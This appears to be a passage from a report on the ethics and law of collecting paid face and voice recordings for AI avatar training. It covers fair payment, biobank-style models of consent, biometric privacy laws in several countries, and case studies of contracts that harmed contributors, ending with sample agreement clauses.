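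Both rates overstate what contributors earn because they count only the recorded minutes. If travel, reading the agreement and setting up the camera take another 40 minutes, the contributor on the higher rate earns $5 an hour and the one on the lower rate earns $1. Paying $15 for the full hour would cost $30,000, and nobody would lose money by reading slowly or asking questions. Everyone who comes to hear the explanation could receive the first $5. If one visitor in ten then refused, about 222 people would leave with $5 each, adding only about $1,100 to the total.

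Payment should cover risk as well as time. Grimwade and colleagues start from a basic hourly wage and add the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. For a study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, they use an American government figure of $9.6 million for the value of a life and get $96 for the risk. In their survey of 264 members of the British public, 92% agreed with paying for risk and also compensating people for actual harm, although 72% thought large payments could impair judgement. Only 28% of experts in infection studies agreed with doing both.

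Nobody knows the equivalent probability for face recordings. Suppose each developer who holds the files creates a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody misuses a contributor's likeness, and that the misuse would cost her $2,000. The risk payment is then $2 per developer. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the payment should be $20, which is more than the wage. A designer who can't say which figure is closer to the truth should do more to reduce the risk before trying to price it.

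A $2 payment won't cover a contributor's $2,000 loss, so the intermediary also needs insurance or a fund for actual harm. On the lower estimate, it should expect two claims among the 2,000 people for each developer, or $4,000 in total. But a victim may be unable to prove where a fraudster got her video. That is a good reason to keep the upfront payment too, since she may receive nothing else.

Payment for *reuse* should grow with the number of developers. The intermediary could pay each contributor a $5 licence fee for every developer that trains on her recording, including the first. Each new developer could also lose the files, so the intermediary should pay the $2 for risk again each time.

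| Offer | Per person | All 2,000 people | Undue inducement | Exploitation | Distribution of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 an hour, recorded time only | $1 | $2,000 | Unlikely | Very likely | Later income all goes to companies |
| $15 an hour, recorded time only | $5 | $10,000 | Unlikely | Likely where travel and set-up are long | Later income all goes to companies |
| $15 for the full hour | $15 | $30,000 | Possible where wages are low | Fair for the time, but nothing for the face | Later income all goes to companies |
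| Full hour, plus risk and first licence | $22 | $44,000 | Somewhat more possible | Much less likely | Fair if only one developer uses it |
| Each further developer, after new consent | $7 more | $14,000 more | Low, if she can easily refuse | Less likely | Contributors share in each sale |

Coercion isn't in the table because it doesn't depend on the price. Both the $1 offer and the $22 offer would be coercive if a contributor's employer threatened to sack her for refusing.

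The $22 offer, with $7 for each further developer, seems the best of these. It costs 22 times as much as the cheapest option, but $44,000 is a modest sum for 667 hours of usable video. Advertisements should mention only the $22. Promising "up to $162" because twenty more developers might use the videos would repeat the worst practice in the Chinese face catalogues. The licence fee is also the part most open to an objection like ANPD's, because it pays for permission rather than for work, as the hourly wage does.

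The same $22 buys different amounts in Nairobi, Chennai and Chicago. Grimwade and colleagues would base the wage on what unskilled workers earn locally and set it higher where those workers are underpaid. This limits undue inducement, but it also gives the intermediary a reason to record everyone in the country with the lowest wages. One compromise is to let the hourly wage vary but keep the $5 licence fee the same everywhere, because a developer gains as much from a face in Nairobi as from one in Chicago.

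The intermediary should pay for each session on the day, in ordinary currency. World's Kenyan users lost their tokens if they withdrew, and its Brazilian users had to wait up to a year for the full amount. Grimwade and colleagues want payment to build up during a study, so that nobody stays in for fear of losing what they have already earned. A contributor who stops an avatar recording after ten minutes should keep the pay for those ten minutes, and one who withdraws a year later should lose only the fees for licences that the intermediary hasn't yet sold.

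## Choosing a form of consent when future uses are unknown

An intermediary that pays contributors again for each new developer also has to decide how to get their consent when it records them, before it can name the later buyers. Medical researchers have argued about the same problem since the 1990s because of biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records for studies that nobody has designed yet. One biobank may supply hundreds of studies a year and keep its samples for decades. Researchers have developed four main forms of consent, each with different requirements for the contributor and the collector.

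### Four procedures

*Specific consent* is agreement to one stated use. The contributor in Nairobi would read which developer wants to train a talking-avatar model on her 20 minutes of recordings, what could go wrong, and how long the developer would keep the files. The intermediary would store her answer with the text she saw. Any other use would need a new request, and not replying would count as refusing.

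The new requests take the most work. If staff spend ten minutes per person sending the request, chasing a reply and recording the answer, one round for 2,000 people takes about 333 hours. Some people will also be impossible to find. Howe, Chadwick and colleagues asked British health researchers to forward a survey to their participants (*Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public*, 2026). Of the 29 researchers who replied, 12 said they had no consent or ethical approval to contact people again, and 7 had no means of doing so. A collector who may want to ask again has to get permission at the start to contact people again.

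*Broad consent* is agreement to a range of future uses not yet known, under stated rules and oversight. The contributor is told what kinds of project the rules allow, who will approve them and which risks they share. She signs once, and nobody asks her again unless a project falls outside that description. Contributors are contacted less often, but somebody has to pay for the oversight. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* distinguishes broad consent from blanket consent, a one-off permission for unrestricted future use. Neon's licence was much closer to blanket consent.

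With *tiered consent*, the contributor says yes or no to each category of use. The collector stores each person's answers and filters the dataset before every delivery. It needs to ask again only about uses that fit no category. The filtering takes work, and uses that some contributors refuse get less data. For example, *Development and evaluation of a voice dataset for voice therapy exercises* (2026) reports that 129 of 175 participants (74%) agreed to open release of their audio. Some of those 129 refused it for their video, which a single question about all recordings would not have shown.

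*Dynamic consent* uses a channel, usually an app or website, to tell people about new uses and let them change their choices over time. In *Dynamic consent*, Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) describe a system in which a person's preferences travel with her data in machine-readable form, so that later holders know what she allowed. A new project can trigger a request, and she can change her settings at any time. Kaye and colleagues list the costs as software, staff time and writing good explanations, but give no figures. The channel also has to keep working for as long as anyone is using the recordings.

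Strictly speaking, dynamic consent is a way of delivering the other forms of consent, as Wiertz and Boldt (2022) point out in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*. Kaye and colleagues agree that someone could use the app to give broad consent and switch off all updates.

### The argument over broad consent

The best-known defence of broad consent is *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, by Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013). They examined six advantages claimed for dynamic consent, including more autonomy, better information and greater control, and found the case weaker than it first appears. Dynamic consent risks encouraging the therapeutic misconception, where people think a study is meant to treat them personally, and it risks turning a project's ethical review into thousands of private decisions. Pär Segerdahl, writing on the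 Ethics Blog (2013), adds that participants could spend the rest of their lives logging in to judge studies of samples they gave decades ago, while researchers come and go.

A stronger argument concerns risk. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, point out that once a biobank has a sample, the main danger to the donor is a leak or misuse of her information. That depends mostly on how the biobank stores and shares data, and much less on the topic of each study. She may therefore learn more about her risks from one form explaining the biobank's rules than from separate forms for fifty studies.

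This is partly true of recordings. A contributor's chance of having her face stolen depends more on the developer's security than on whether its avatar is used for advertising or teaching. But the intermediary gives complete copies to companies with their own security, so an explanation of the intermediary's rules covers only part of the risk.

Wiertz and Boldt reply that the argument treats consent as if it served only to avoid harm. People may also want to decide which purposes they support. A contributor could reasonably object to her gestures improving an avatar for political propaganda, even if her video never leaks.

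Hofmann (2009), in *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, rejects broad consent by examining its defenders' own criteria. They say that the benefits are high and the risks low, that it respects autonomy and that it fits current practice, and they add conditions such as safe handling, a right to withdraw and approval by an ethics board. Hofmann argues that these criteria are either too strict to allow any research or too weak to deal with the real problems. The appeal to current practice is poor, since a common practice can still be wrong. But his dilemma seems overstated, because some conditions are demanding yet workable. South African rules, for instance, allow broad consent only if researchers get ethics approval for each future study, according to *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples*.

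His warning applies best to vague descriptions. Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues (2017) mention in *Dynamic Consent* that the data regulator suspended LifeGene, a Swedish biobank, because its consent form didn't describe the planned research clearly enough.

Kaye and colleagues object to broad consent because it usually makes people accept every project or none. Someone who dislikes one project has to leave the biobank, whereas with dynamic consent she could refuse that project and stay. They also say that the burden of dynamic consent is exaggerated, because people can choose how often the biobank contacts them.

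A post on a BMJ blog also argues that dynamic consent gives random or ill-considered choices the same weight as autonomous ones. Mikkelsen and colleagues worry that nobody can tell whether a relative is standing over the person as she consents on a screen. A hospital that used to get consent in a private room would lose that safeguard, but this matters less for a company whose contributors already sign up at home on their phones.

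Tiered consent can work as a compromise only if its categories stay clear. Mikkelsen and colleagues imagine a donor who agrees to cancer research on the assumption that it won't involve cloning human tissue. If cloning later becomes a standard technique, the biobank will still use her sample because it has no record of her assumption. Similarly, a contributor might allow "entertainment" with comedy in mind and end up improving a model for pornography.

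The two camps have moved closer together. Steinsbekk and colleagues accept that biobanks could borrow communication methods from dynamic consent. Mikkelsen and colleagues want a reviewer to check whether each new study is within what participants agreed to, and want participants to keep receiving information. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025) proposes a single broad consent followed by regular notices of finished and planned studies, with the option to withdraw from any of them. The main remaining dispute is whether a study can include someone who ignores the notice, which this proposal allows and specific consent does not.

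### What people prefer and what they remember

Surveys don't show a clear favourite. Howe and colleagues found that, in 2019 and 2020, 39% of 1,510 British respondents wanted to consent once to data sharing and 41.7% wanted researchers to ask every time. In Switzerland, *Willingness to participate in a personalized health cohort* (2024) reports that 44% of about 1,300 people preferred general consent, 30% specific and 21% dynamic. Among 176 Irish cancer patients in *Research opportunities in precision oncology* (2025), 76% preferred a one-time approval. An American national survey quoted in *Genes, cells, and biobanks* (2017) found that nearly 44% considered blanket consent unacceptable. The wording and the options offered differed between surveys, so averaging these figures would be rash.

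In a much larger American survey of 13,000 respondents, about two-thirds were willing to take part whatever the type of consent or sharing, according to *Studying the impact of translational genomic research*. Black respondents and people with lower incomes, less education or less trust in researchers were more reluctant.

People are more consistent about companies. In the Swiss study, 97% would share their data with Swiss research institutions, but only 26% with the pharmaceutical industry and 19% with the fitness industry. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* (2026) describes British focus groups in which participants were suspicious of companies even when the stated aim was better healthcare. They preferred strictly defined purposes and named users. Most people interviewed for an Australian study, *Commercialisation fears and preferred forms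 of governance* (2024), accepted commercial access as long as there was suitable oversight and the companies were open about what they did.

The most useful evidence comes from people's choices about their own data. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,212 Australians who had genetic screening before or during family planning. They could answer ten optional questions about future use, and 23.5% did. Of those, 78.2% allowed use by universities, 33.7% allowed use by companies, and 57.5% wanted to be notified every time their information was shared.

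The other three-quarters gave broad consent on a different page, but that is weak evidence that they preferred it. Most people used a portal that put the ten questions on a separate page, and 91% of the portal users who made no choices never opened that page. When the same questions were a step in enrolment, 75 of 86 people working without help answered them. That group is small, and most of its members were there because of a technical problem, but the difference is large. A collector can greatly change how many people appear to prefer broad consent by deciding where to put the questions.

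The Australian study also suggests that dynamic consent creates less work than Segerdahl fears. Only 6.7% of the portal users who had made choices ever changed one, and about 60% of the changes came within an hour of the first answer. But 43 people made changes after learning by email that the portal was about to close and their answers would become final. If people have to log in without being prompted, their recorded choices will therefore mostly reflect what they thought on the first day, so the collector needs to send messages.

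Whether people feel informed is also a poor guide to what they know. *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare* (2025) reports that 78% of participants in a Canadian biobank thought the consent discussion had helped them understand enough, but only 20% remembered hearing that for-profit drug companies might use their samples. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* (2015) cites a Swedish biobank in which fewer than a third of donors knew they could withdraw. *Attitudes of blood and plasma donors towards biobanking for longitudinal health research* (2025) reports that 73% of 409 Dutch blood donors had never heard of a biobank or weren't sure. After reading a definition, 99% said they would definitely or probably let a biobank use their leftover blood.

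The Dutch donors may have been right to agree, but their quick agreement shows that a high consent rate is weak evidence that people understood the terms. Before each contributor signs, an intermediary could ask her whether it can sell her video to another company without asking her. If she gets the answer wrong, the intermediary should explain the terms again.

People who sell their recordings have already accepted at least one company, so the Australian figure of 33.7% probably understates how many would agree to a second one. Still, the figure shows that the intermediary can't assume they would agree.

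### The Havasupai samples

The Havasupai are a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon and have a very high rate of diabetes. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from tribe members, who believed they were helping to study the disease. The consent form was broader, covering behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon.

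Tribe members found out in 2003 and sued. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 of them and return the remaining samples. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the form covered the later studies.

The researchers could cite the broad wording of the consent, but the donors could reply that they had heard about diabetes. The donors were wronged without any leak of information, which supports Wiertz and Boldt's objection to the view that consent is mainly about informational risk. The research also affected people who never gave blood, so some ethicists favour asking the group as well as the individual.

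If a data company's recruiter talks about friendly customer-service avatars but the consent form says "AI systems", contributors will reasonably think they agreed only to the avatars. The company should keep the recruiter's script with the signed forms because it is evidence of what people understood.

### 23andMe's change of owner

Consent can also go wrong when the use stays the same but the data gets a new owner. 23andMe sold DNA tests to about 15 million people, many of whom also agreed to let it use their data for research. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. The drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a $256 million bid, but TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit created by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million and got the data and saliva samples.

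23andMe's privacy statement had warned that a bankruptcy could transfer customers' information to a new owner. Anyone who trusted the company with their data had therefore also accepted an unknown buyer. The actual change was fairly mild because the founder stayed in charge, but a pharmaceutical company came close to acquiring customers' DNA data. The buyer received the data of customers who didn't act to prevent the transfer.

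A settlement over 23andMe's 2023 data breach preserves customers' right to have their data deleted (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*, 2026), though the bankruptcy court still had to approve the deal when Bonta announced it. The breach exposed information about nearly 7 million people (Smalley, *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*, 2026).

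A small intermediary is much more likely to fail than a university hospital, and its recordings may be the only asset its creditors want. Contributors should know in advance what would happen to their recordings if it failed. The safest rule is to treat a transfer to a new owner as a new use that requires fresh consent, so that the new owner never receives the files of people who don't reply.

### What a biobank has and an intermediary lacks

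*Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes broad consent as consent to governance rather than to research. The donor trusts a group of people to choose individual projects for her. Whether that is reasonable depends on who those people are and which projects they can refuse.

A biobank's ethics committee can turn down a study that would earn the institution money. Many data companies have nothing similar. A company could set up a committee, and the same article on genetic biobanks recommends including participants. But the members would need the power to stop a sale and some protection against being dismissed for using it.

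A biobank also has a public purpose. A donor may not care which disease researchers study, since most of the results could help patients. AI training has no such common aim, because it can produce both a tutor for deaf children and a tool for impersonating people's relatives. The intermediary has to shorten the list of permitted uses until a contributor can picture what is on it, because more oversight won't give those uses a common aim.

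Biobanks' access control is easier to copy. A biobank can give samples only to approved researchers under an agreement about storage and sharing, and an intermediary can do the same for developers. When approval is automatic, as at Hub Labs, nobody has the chance to decide that a use goes too far.

Finally, some biobanks have to report back to participants. In Norway, people who gave broad consent are entitled to regular information about the project, according to NTNU's *Consent from participants in health research*. But Neon's callers can't find out which labs have their voices. Sending contributors the name of each buyer would cost very little, although some buyers will want secrecy.

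An intermediary that copies a biobank's broad consent form without these safeguards is really asking for blanket consent.

### Choosing for the 2,000 recordings

| Form | What the contributor agrees to | When the intermediary asks again | Main cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | One named developer trains one kind of avatar model | Before any other developer or purpose | About 333 staff hours per round, at ten minutes each | A one-off internal dataset |
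| Broad | Avatar projects on a short list, each approved by an independent committee | When a project is not on the list | The committee and regular reports | A public-interest collection with real oversight |
| Tiered | Separate answers on voice, face, resale and open release | When a use fits no category | Sorting, and less data for some uses | An open release, as a separate choice |
| Dynamic | A first use, then later ones through an app or text message | Before each sale | A channel that works for years | A dataset for resale |

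For *a one-off internal dataset*, specific consent is clearly best. With only one developer and one round of questions, the usual complaint about cost hardly applies. The description should cover improved versions of the same avatar model, so that the developer doesn't have to contact 2,000 people for every update, but it shouldn't include face recognition just because the developer might want that later.

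*A dataset for resale* needs dynamic consent, with a specific request sent to each participant for each buyer. The message would name the developer, describe the model and offer the $7, and no reply would mean no sale. If only 33.7% agreed, as in the Australian study, the second developer would get 674 people and about 225 hours of video instead of 667. That would be a serious commercial loss, and the intermediary should warn buyers before quoting a size. But the missing video comes from people who refused or never answered, and selling it anyway would defeat the purpose of asking.

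The channel also has to suit the contributors. The Kenyan speech project found that its own app ran badly on older phones, so text messages may work better than an elaborate website. Kaye and colleagues suggest letting people choose between letters, email and texts. A contributor who doesn't want to hear about every sale could ask the intermediary to refuse automatically. Automatic acceptance is harder to justify, unless she limits it to a kind of buyer and use already described to her.

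Dynamic consent doesn't work for an open release, because the collector no longer controls the copies. The contributor has to decide once, and she gives blanket consent whatever the form calls it. She should therefore decide about the release separately from the recording. In *AlbEmo* (Loka, Lili and colleagues, 2026), ten paid speakers of Albanian gave separate permission for the recording, its public release and the publication of their demographic details. The consent form also warned them that nobody could take back released files.

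Even so, the public files list each speaker's sex, age group, home region and other languages. All ten were staff or students at one university, or members of their families, so a colleague could probably identify some of them. Releasing faces openly is even riskier, and an avatar developer rarely needs to do it.

If the intermediary offers it anyway, the question should come after the contributor has watched her own recording, with neither answer ticked in advance. She should get the same payment for the session whether she says yes or no.

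## Writing and checking the agreement

An intermediary that promises to ask contributors again before each sale has to put that promise in writing. The document they sign is both a contract about the footage and the record of their consent to the use of their personal data. Courts judge the contract and the consent separately, so a licence can be binding as a contract even if the consent is void.

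Which law applies depends on where people and companies are. For the 2,000 recordings, Illinois law matters if the intermediary records anyone in Illinois. European law matters if the intermediary or a developer operates from the EU, even when the contributor lives in Nairobi. Chinese law matters to anyone who buys from the face catalogues.

### Whether the recording is biometric data

Under Article 4(14) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a face video becomes biometric data only when "specific technical processing" makes it possible to identify the person. The UK regulator makes the same distinction.

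The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), known as BIPA, instead lists what it covers: iris and retina scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs. Companies have argued that this exclusion also applies to templates computed from photographs, but in *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court let users sue over face templates that Facebook had made from their pictures.

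Under both laws, the strictest rules apply once someone computes a template. An avatar company can avoid much of the burden of these rules by promising not to compute any, but it should check with its engineers first, because some avatar systems use face recognition software during training to keep the generated face looking like the portrait. An intermediary might also use such software to catch people who sign up twice. A developer of speaker recognition can't make this promise, because templates are its product.

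A recording can fall under Article 9 of the GDPR even if no biometric template is made from it. The article also protects data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or health, and a contributor may talk about all of these in a 20-minute conversation.

### Whether consent is the right legal basis

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal grounds for using personal data, and a company needs at least one. One ground is a contract with the contributor, which may suit a paid recording because the company can't fulfil the contract without handling her footage. Article 9 also prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people unless a further exception applies. The exception that fits a paid collection is *explicit consent* for specified purposes, since a contract isn't on the Article 9 list.

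A developer might prefer to rely on its "legitimate interests", which requires no consent, but it has to weigh those interests against the rights of the people in the data. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would make this basis easier to use. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

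Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Council would let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, though people could still object. In *AI* (2026), noyb, the privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls the change "digital expropriation" and says the interests of AI companies would automatically prevail. Even on Rudl's milder reading, a developer could train on a person's face without asking them.

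Some limits would remain. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council kept the current definition of personal data. Replacing names with codes would therefore not in itself take recordings out of the GDPR. The Council also backed an exception for sensitive data in AI development, with what The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) calls added safeguards. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (mid-2026), the Council's version covered only sensitive data left in a dataset by accident. If that limit survives, the exception won't help an intermediary that makes face templates on purpose.

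None of this is law yet. Rudl expected the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, but *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv dated 7 December 2026, says the Parliament has paused its talks after a split in the largest party group. Anyone drafting an agreement now should follow the existing GDPR. A company that starts with consent also can't count on switching to another legal ground later. The Brazilian regulator refused to let World do so.

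### What to disclose and how to get agreement

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it by a statement or a clear action. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person agreed. If the request is part of a longer document, it must be clearly separate from the rest and in plain language. The company must tell people before they agree that they can withdraw their consent, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. A company that collects consent with a tap on a phone therefore can't require a signed letter to withdraw it.

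Under Article 7, courts must also look closely at whether a contract depends on consent to something that isn't needed to carry it out. The $22 payment can reasonably depend on avatar training, because that is what the contributor is selling, but it shouldn't depend on her also letting the company build a face recognition product.

BIPA requires a company to tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric data, for what specific purpose, and how long it will store and use the data. The person must then sign a release, which can be done electronically. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data when the original purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

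Faces and voices are sensitive personal information under China's Personal Information Protection Law, as the law professor Wu Shenkuo points out in Workers' Daily's *卖脸卖声的“躺赚”噱头后，藏着诸多风险* (2026). The law requires *separate consent* for using such information, which means that a person agrees specifically to that use, not just to general terms. A company must get separate consent again before it passes the data to another company, and it must tell the person who will receive it, so a blanket permission to resell is hard to reconcile with the law.

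In 2026 Chinese regulators also published draft rules on digital humans, the synthetic presenters and actors used in live streams and dramas. The rules would require a company to get consent before using someone's sensitive data to model or generate a digital human. If the person withdrew consent, the company would have to delete the data and take other steps to undo the effects. The rules were still a draft when Workers' Daily described them in November.

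India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no special category for biometric data, so a face gets the same protection as an email address. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and people can ask for the notice in English or any of 22 Indian languages. These duties don't take effect until 2027. If an intermediary records people in Chennai before then and keeps using the recordings once they do, it will have to send those people a notice, so it may as well write the notice now.

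Contributors in Kenya also have data protection rights, and the High Court there faulted Worldcoin for using one consent for several purposes.

### What a contributor can't sign away

Some terms are void however clearly the company explains them. Under Illinois's BIPA, for example, a company may disclose someone's biometric data if she consents, but it may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" the data even with her consent. The scope of "otherwise profit" is unclear, but a contributor in Illinois clearly can't authorise an intermediary to sell her face template. The legislature's reason was that people can change a stolen social security number but not their biology.

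Each person can claim at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A 2024 amendment limits that person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. If the intermediary negligently made templates of 44 people in Illinois without the notice and release, it could owe them $44,000, as much as it planned to pay all 2,000 contributors.

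The amendment gives a reseller less protection. Its limit on claims covers only repeated disclosure to the same recipient, so the reseller could owe another $1,000 per person for each new developer that gets the templates without permission. The limit also doesn't mention the ban on sales.

Under the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), nobody can give up the right to withdraw consent, and any part of a consent form that breaks the regulation isn't binding. The word "irrevocable" may have effect for the copyright in the footage, but it can't keep consent in force after the person has withdrawn it. Member states may decide that explicit consent isn't enough for certain sensitive uses. India's Act gives the example of an insurance customer who agrees to give up her right to complain to the data protection board. Her consent to the use of her data stands, but the waiver is invalid.

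A void clause can still do harm, because a contributor who reads that her licence is irrevocable will probably believe it and never try to withdraw.

### California's test for digital replicas

California's AB 2602, passed in 2024, sets a more practical test than the vague word "specific". It covers contracts that let a company use a digital replica of someone's voice or likeness. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927*, a clause is unenforceable only if three conditions are all met: the replica replaces work the person would otherwise have done herself, the clause lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses, and she had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights for her nor a union agreement that covers them.

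A vague clause can therefore still be enforceable if the performer had a lawyer. The law firm Proskauer (2024) notes that the law also treats the description as adequate when the contract doesn't spell out the uses, provided they are consistent with the contract and with the character of the original recording. The law voids only the clause itself, and only for new performances made with the replica from 2025 onwards, so the rest of the agreement stands.

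An earlier version of the bill was more demanding. The California Assembly's analysis of that version, *AB 2602*, describes a requirement to "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses". The film studios' association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and the committee proposed to adopt many of the association's amendments. The final wording is easier to satisfy and probably better, because nobody can list every use of a new technology, and companies that had to try would produce long lists that no performer would read.

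AB 2602 wouldn't cover most of the 2,000 contributors, because a general avatar model doesn't copy any one of them, and a student in Nairobi, for example, wouldn't otherwise have been hired to appear in the videos it makes. A drafter can still use the law's test of whether a clause is specific enough by showing the clause to a stranger, describing a possible use and asking whether the clause allows it. The stranger could answer if the clause said "software that animates customer-service avatars", but not if it said only "AI systems".

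The condition about lawyers is harder to copy, because an hour with a lawyer costs far more than $22. The intermediary could pay one independent lawyer to negotiate the standard terms on behalf of all contributors. Twenty hours at $300 an hour would cost $6,000, or $3 per contributor. This may not satisfy a statute written for individual performers, but it would give contributors someone whose job is to object to bad terms.

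### Clauses that have caused trouble

Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, licensed his image to an AI marketing company. He later saw himself on TikTok and Instagram as a surgeon or gynaecologist, promoting dubious cures such as lemon balm tea for weight loss. His contract prevented him from getting the videos removed. The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms*, a report by the news agency AFP, also quotes the lawyer Alyssa Malchiodi, who warns against broad, perpetual and irrevocable contract language. She says her clients hadn't fully understood what they were agreeing to.

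Even a short licence can allow uses that the person didn't expect. Adam Coy, a 29-year-old actor and director in New York, sold a company called MCM the use of his face and voice for one year, for $1,000. A few months later, his partner's mother found videos in which his avatar claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters. The contract allowed this because it ruled out only pornography, alcohol and tobacco. Coy still calls it decent money for little work. Lists of forbidden uses usually miss the ones nobody anticipated. A contract that listed permitted uses and refused all others would have protected him.

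Connor Yeates, a British actor who was sleeping on a friend's sofa, signed a three-year contract with the avatar company Synthesia for €4,600. His avatar then appeared in videos promoting Ibrahim Traoré, who had taken power in Burkina Faso in a coup. Synthesia says its moderators missed the videos because of a gap in its rules, and that it has since introduced new procedures. If only a company's policy keeps a contributor out of propaganda, the contract should include that policy so that the contributor has a claim when the policy fails.

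Permission to "modify" or to make "derivative works" looks like routine legal wording, and granting it used to be fairly safe. In *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon*, Preminger and Kugler (2024) point out that a studio with broad rights could once do only so much with the film it had, but software has removed that limit. They would require companies to get a separate licence for deepfakes, and they mention an alleged proposal by studios to scan extras for one day's wage and reuse the scans forever.

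The fashion model Francheska Pujols is suing the retailer Rainbow USA over AI-altered images of her. Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* summarises her complaint, filed in a New York state court. She had licensed photographs from particular shoots and allowed certain changes to them. She says Rainbow used AI to show her in poses, clothes and settings she had never been photographed in, and that at least one image exposed undergarments she hadn't modelled. Her claims include unauthorised use of her likeness, false endorsement and defamation. The case is at an early stage, and the court hasn't decided whether permission to alter a picture also covers creating a new one with the same face. An agreement can avoid this dispute by allowing cropping and colour correction and prohibiting new depictions.

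A recruiter's statements can also limit the licence. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors, recorded scripts for anonymous clients on the freelance website Fiverr, for $1,200 and $400. They say the clients promised to use the recordings only for research or internal tests. The clients worked for Lovo, an AI voice company. The actors say Lovo then sold synthetic copies of their voices under other names, and they sued the company in federal court in New York.

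In July 2025 the judge dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, partly because copyright protects a recording and not the sound of a voice. He let them continue with claims for breach of contract and under New York's laws on likeness and consumer protection, but did not decide whether Lovo is liable. Contributors should still save the recruiter's messages, since the court in this case may find that promises made in a chat formed the contract.

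Other clauses attract less attention because they come at the end. A licence to a company "and its successors and assigns" lets the company sell the licence or pass it on in a bankruptcy like 23andMe's. Adding "affiliates" can extend the licence to dozens of other companies. If contributors have to agree again before each sale, the agreement must omit these words, or they will cancel that requirement.

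An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court, sometimes in another country. David Heller, who delivered food for Uber in Toronto, would have had to pay about $14,500 in fees to begin an arbitration governed by Dutch law. Canada's Supreme Court struck the clause down in 2020 as unconscionable. A contributor with a $22 claim has even less reason to start such a case, so a foreign arbitration clause usually leaves her with no remedy.

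### An agreement that controls the price

In the face-licensing agreement that Workers' Daily obtained from a Chinese platform, several bad clauses reinforce one another. The contributor promises to supply her likeness at the lowest price anywhere online, and owes 10,000 yuan each time she breaks that promise. The platform may set and change the price of her likeness as it wishes, and she can't treat a change as a breach or ask for compensation.

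At the 100 yuan that ordinary users reportedly earn per short video, an unknown actress would need 100 uses to cover the penalty for one breach, even before the platform took its share. She may also find it hard to work elsewhere, because any cheaper deal, such as accepting 300 yuan from a friend's production, could trigger the penalty.

The Beijing lawyer Lin Shen says the platform controls pricing, sales and withdrawal. Once contributors tick a box, sales go through automatically. Lin thinks the terms look obviously unfair, which under Chinese law can allow a court to cancel a contract. But a contributor would have to sue over a few hundred yuan. Wu adds that it is very hard to prove that a particular AI video came from a particular licence.

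The same investigation found a problem with clauses that make payment depend on approval. A woman recorded more than 1,000 dialect clips for a voice-training app that had promised 0.5 yuan per clip, or over 500 yuan in total. The app's operator refused to pay, saying the recordings had failed review. Companies can reasonably reject bad audio, as the Kenyan speech project did, but they should have to delete the recordings they reject. Otherwise, they could get training data for free by rejecting usable recordings.

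### Two clauses for the 2,000 recordings

Here are a bad clause and a sound one for the talking-avatar collection, compared subject by subject. "The collector" is the intermediary, and "Developer A" stands for the first buyer's real name. The sound clause assumes that Developer A can train its model without templates.

| Subject | Bad clause | Sound clause |
|---|---|---|
| Use | I grant the collector all rights in my recording, face and voice for any purpose, including AI systems, in all media now known or later invented. | Developer A may use my 20-minute recording to train and test software that animates talking avatars for customer service and teaching. Every other use needs my separate agreement. |
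| Copies of me | The collector may modify the recording and make derivative works without my approval. | Nobody may use the recording to make a face or voice that people could recognise as mine, or to compute a face or voice template. |
| Time and withdrawal | These rights are perpetual and irrevocable. | Developer A will delete its copies after three years. It may keep using the finished model but may not train on my recording again. I can withdraw earlier by text message, and I keep the money I have received. |
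| Other companies | The collector may sell or transfer these rights to anyone, including its successors, assigns and affiliates. | Before another developer or a new owner of the collector gets my recording, the collector will text me its name and plans. If I don't reply, the answer is no. Each further developer I accept means another $7 for me. |
| Payment | The collector will pay me $22 if it approves the recording, at its sole discretion. | The collector will pay me $15 today for my time, whatever the quality of the recording. If the recording passes review, I also get $7 today for the first developer. If it fails, the collector will delete it within 30 days. |
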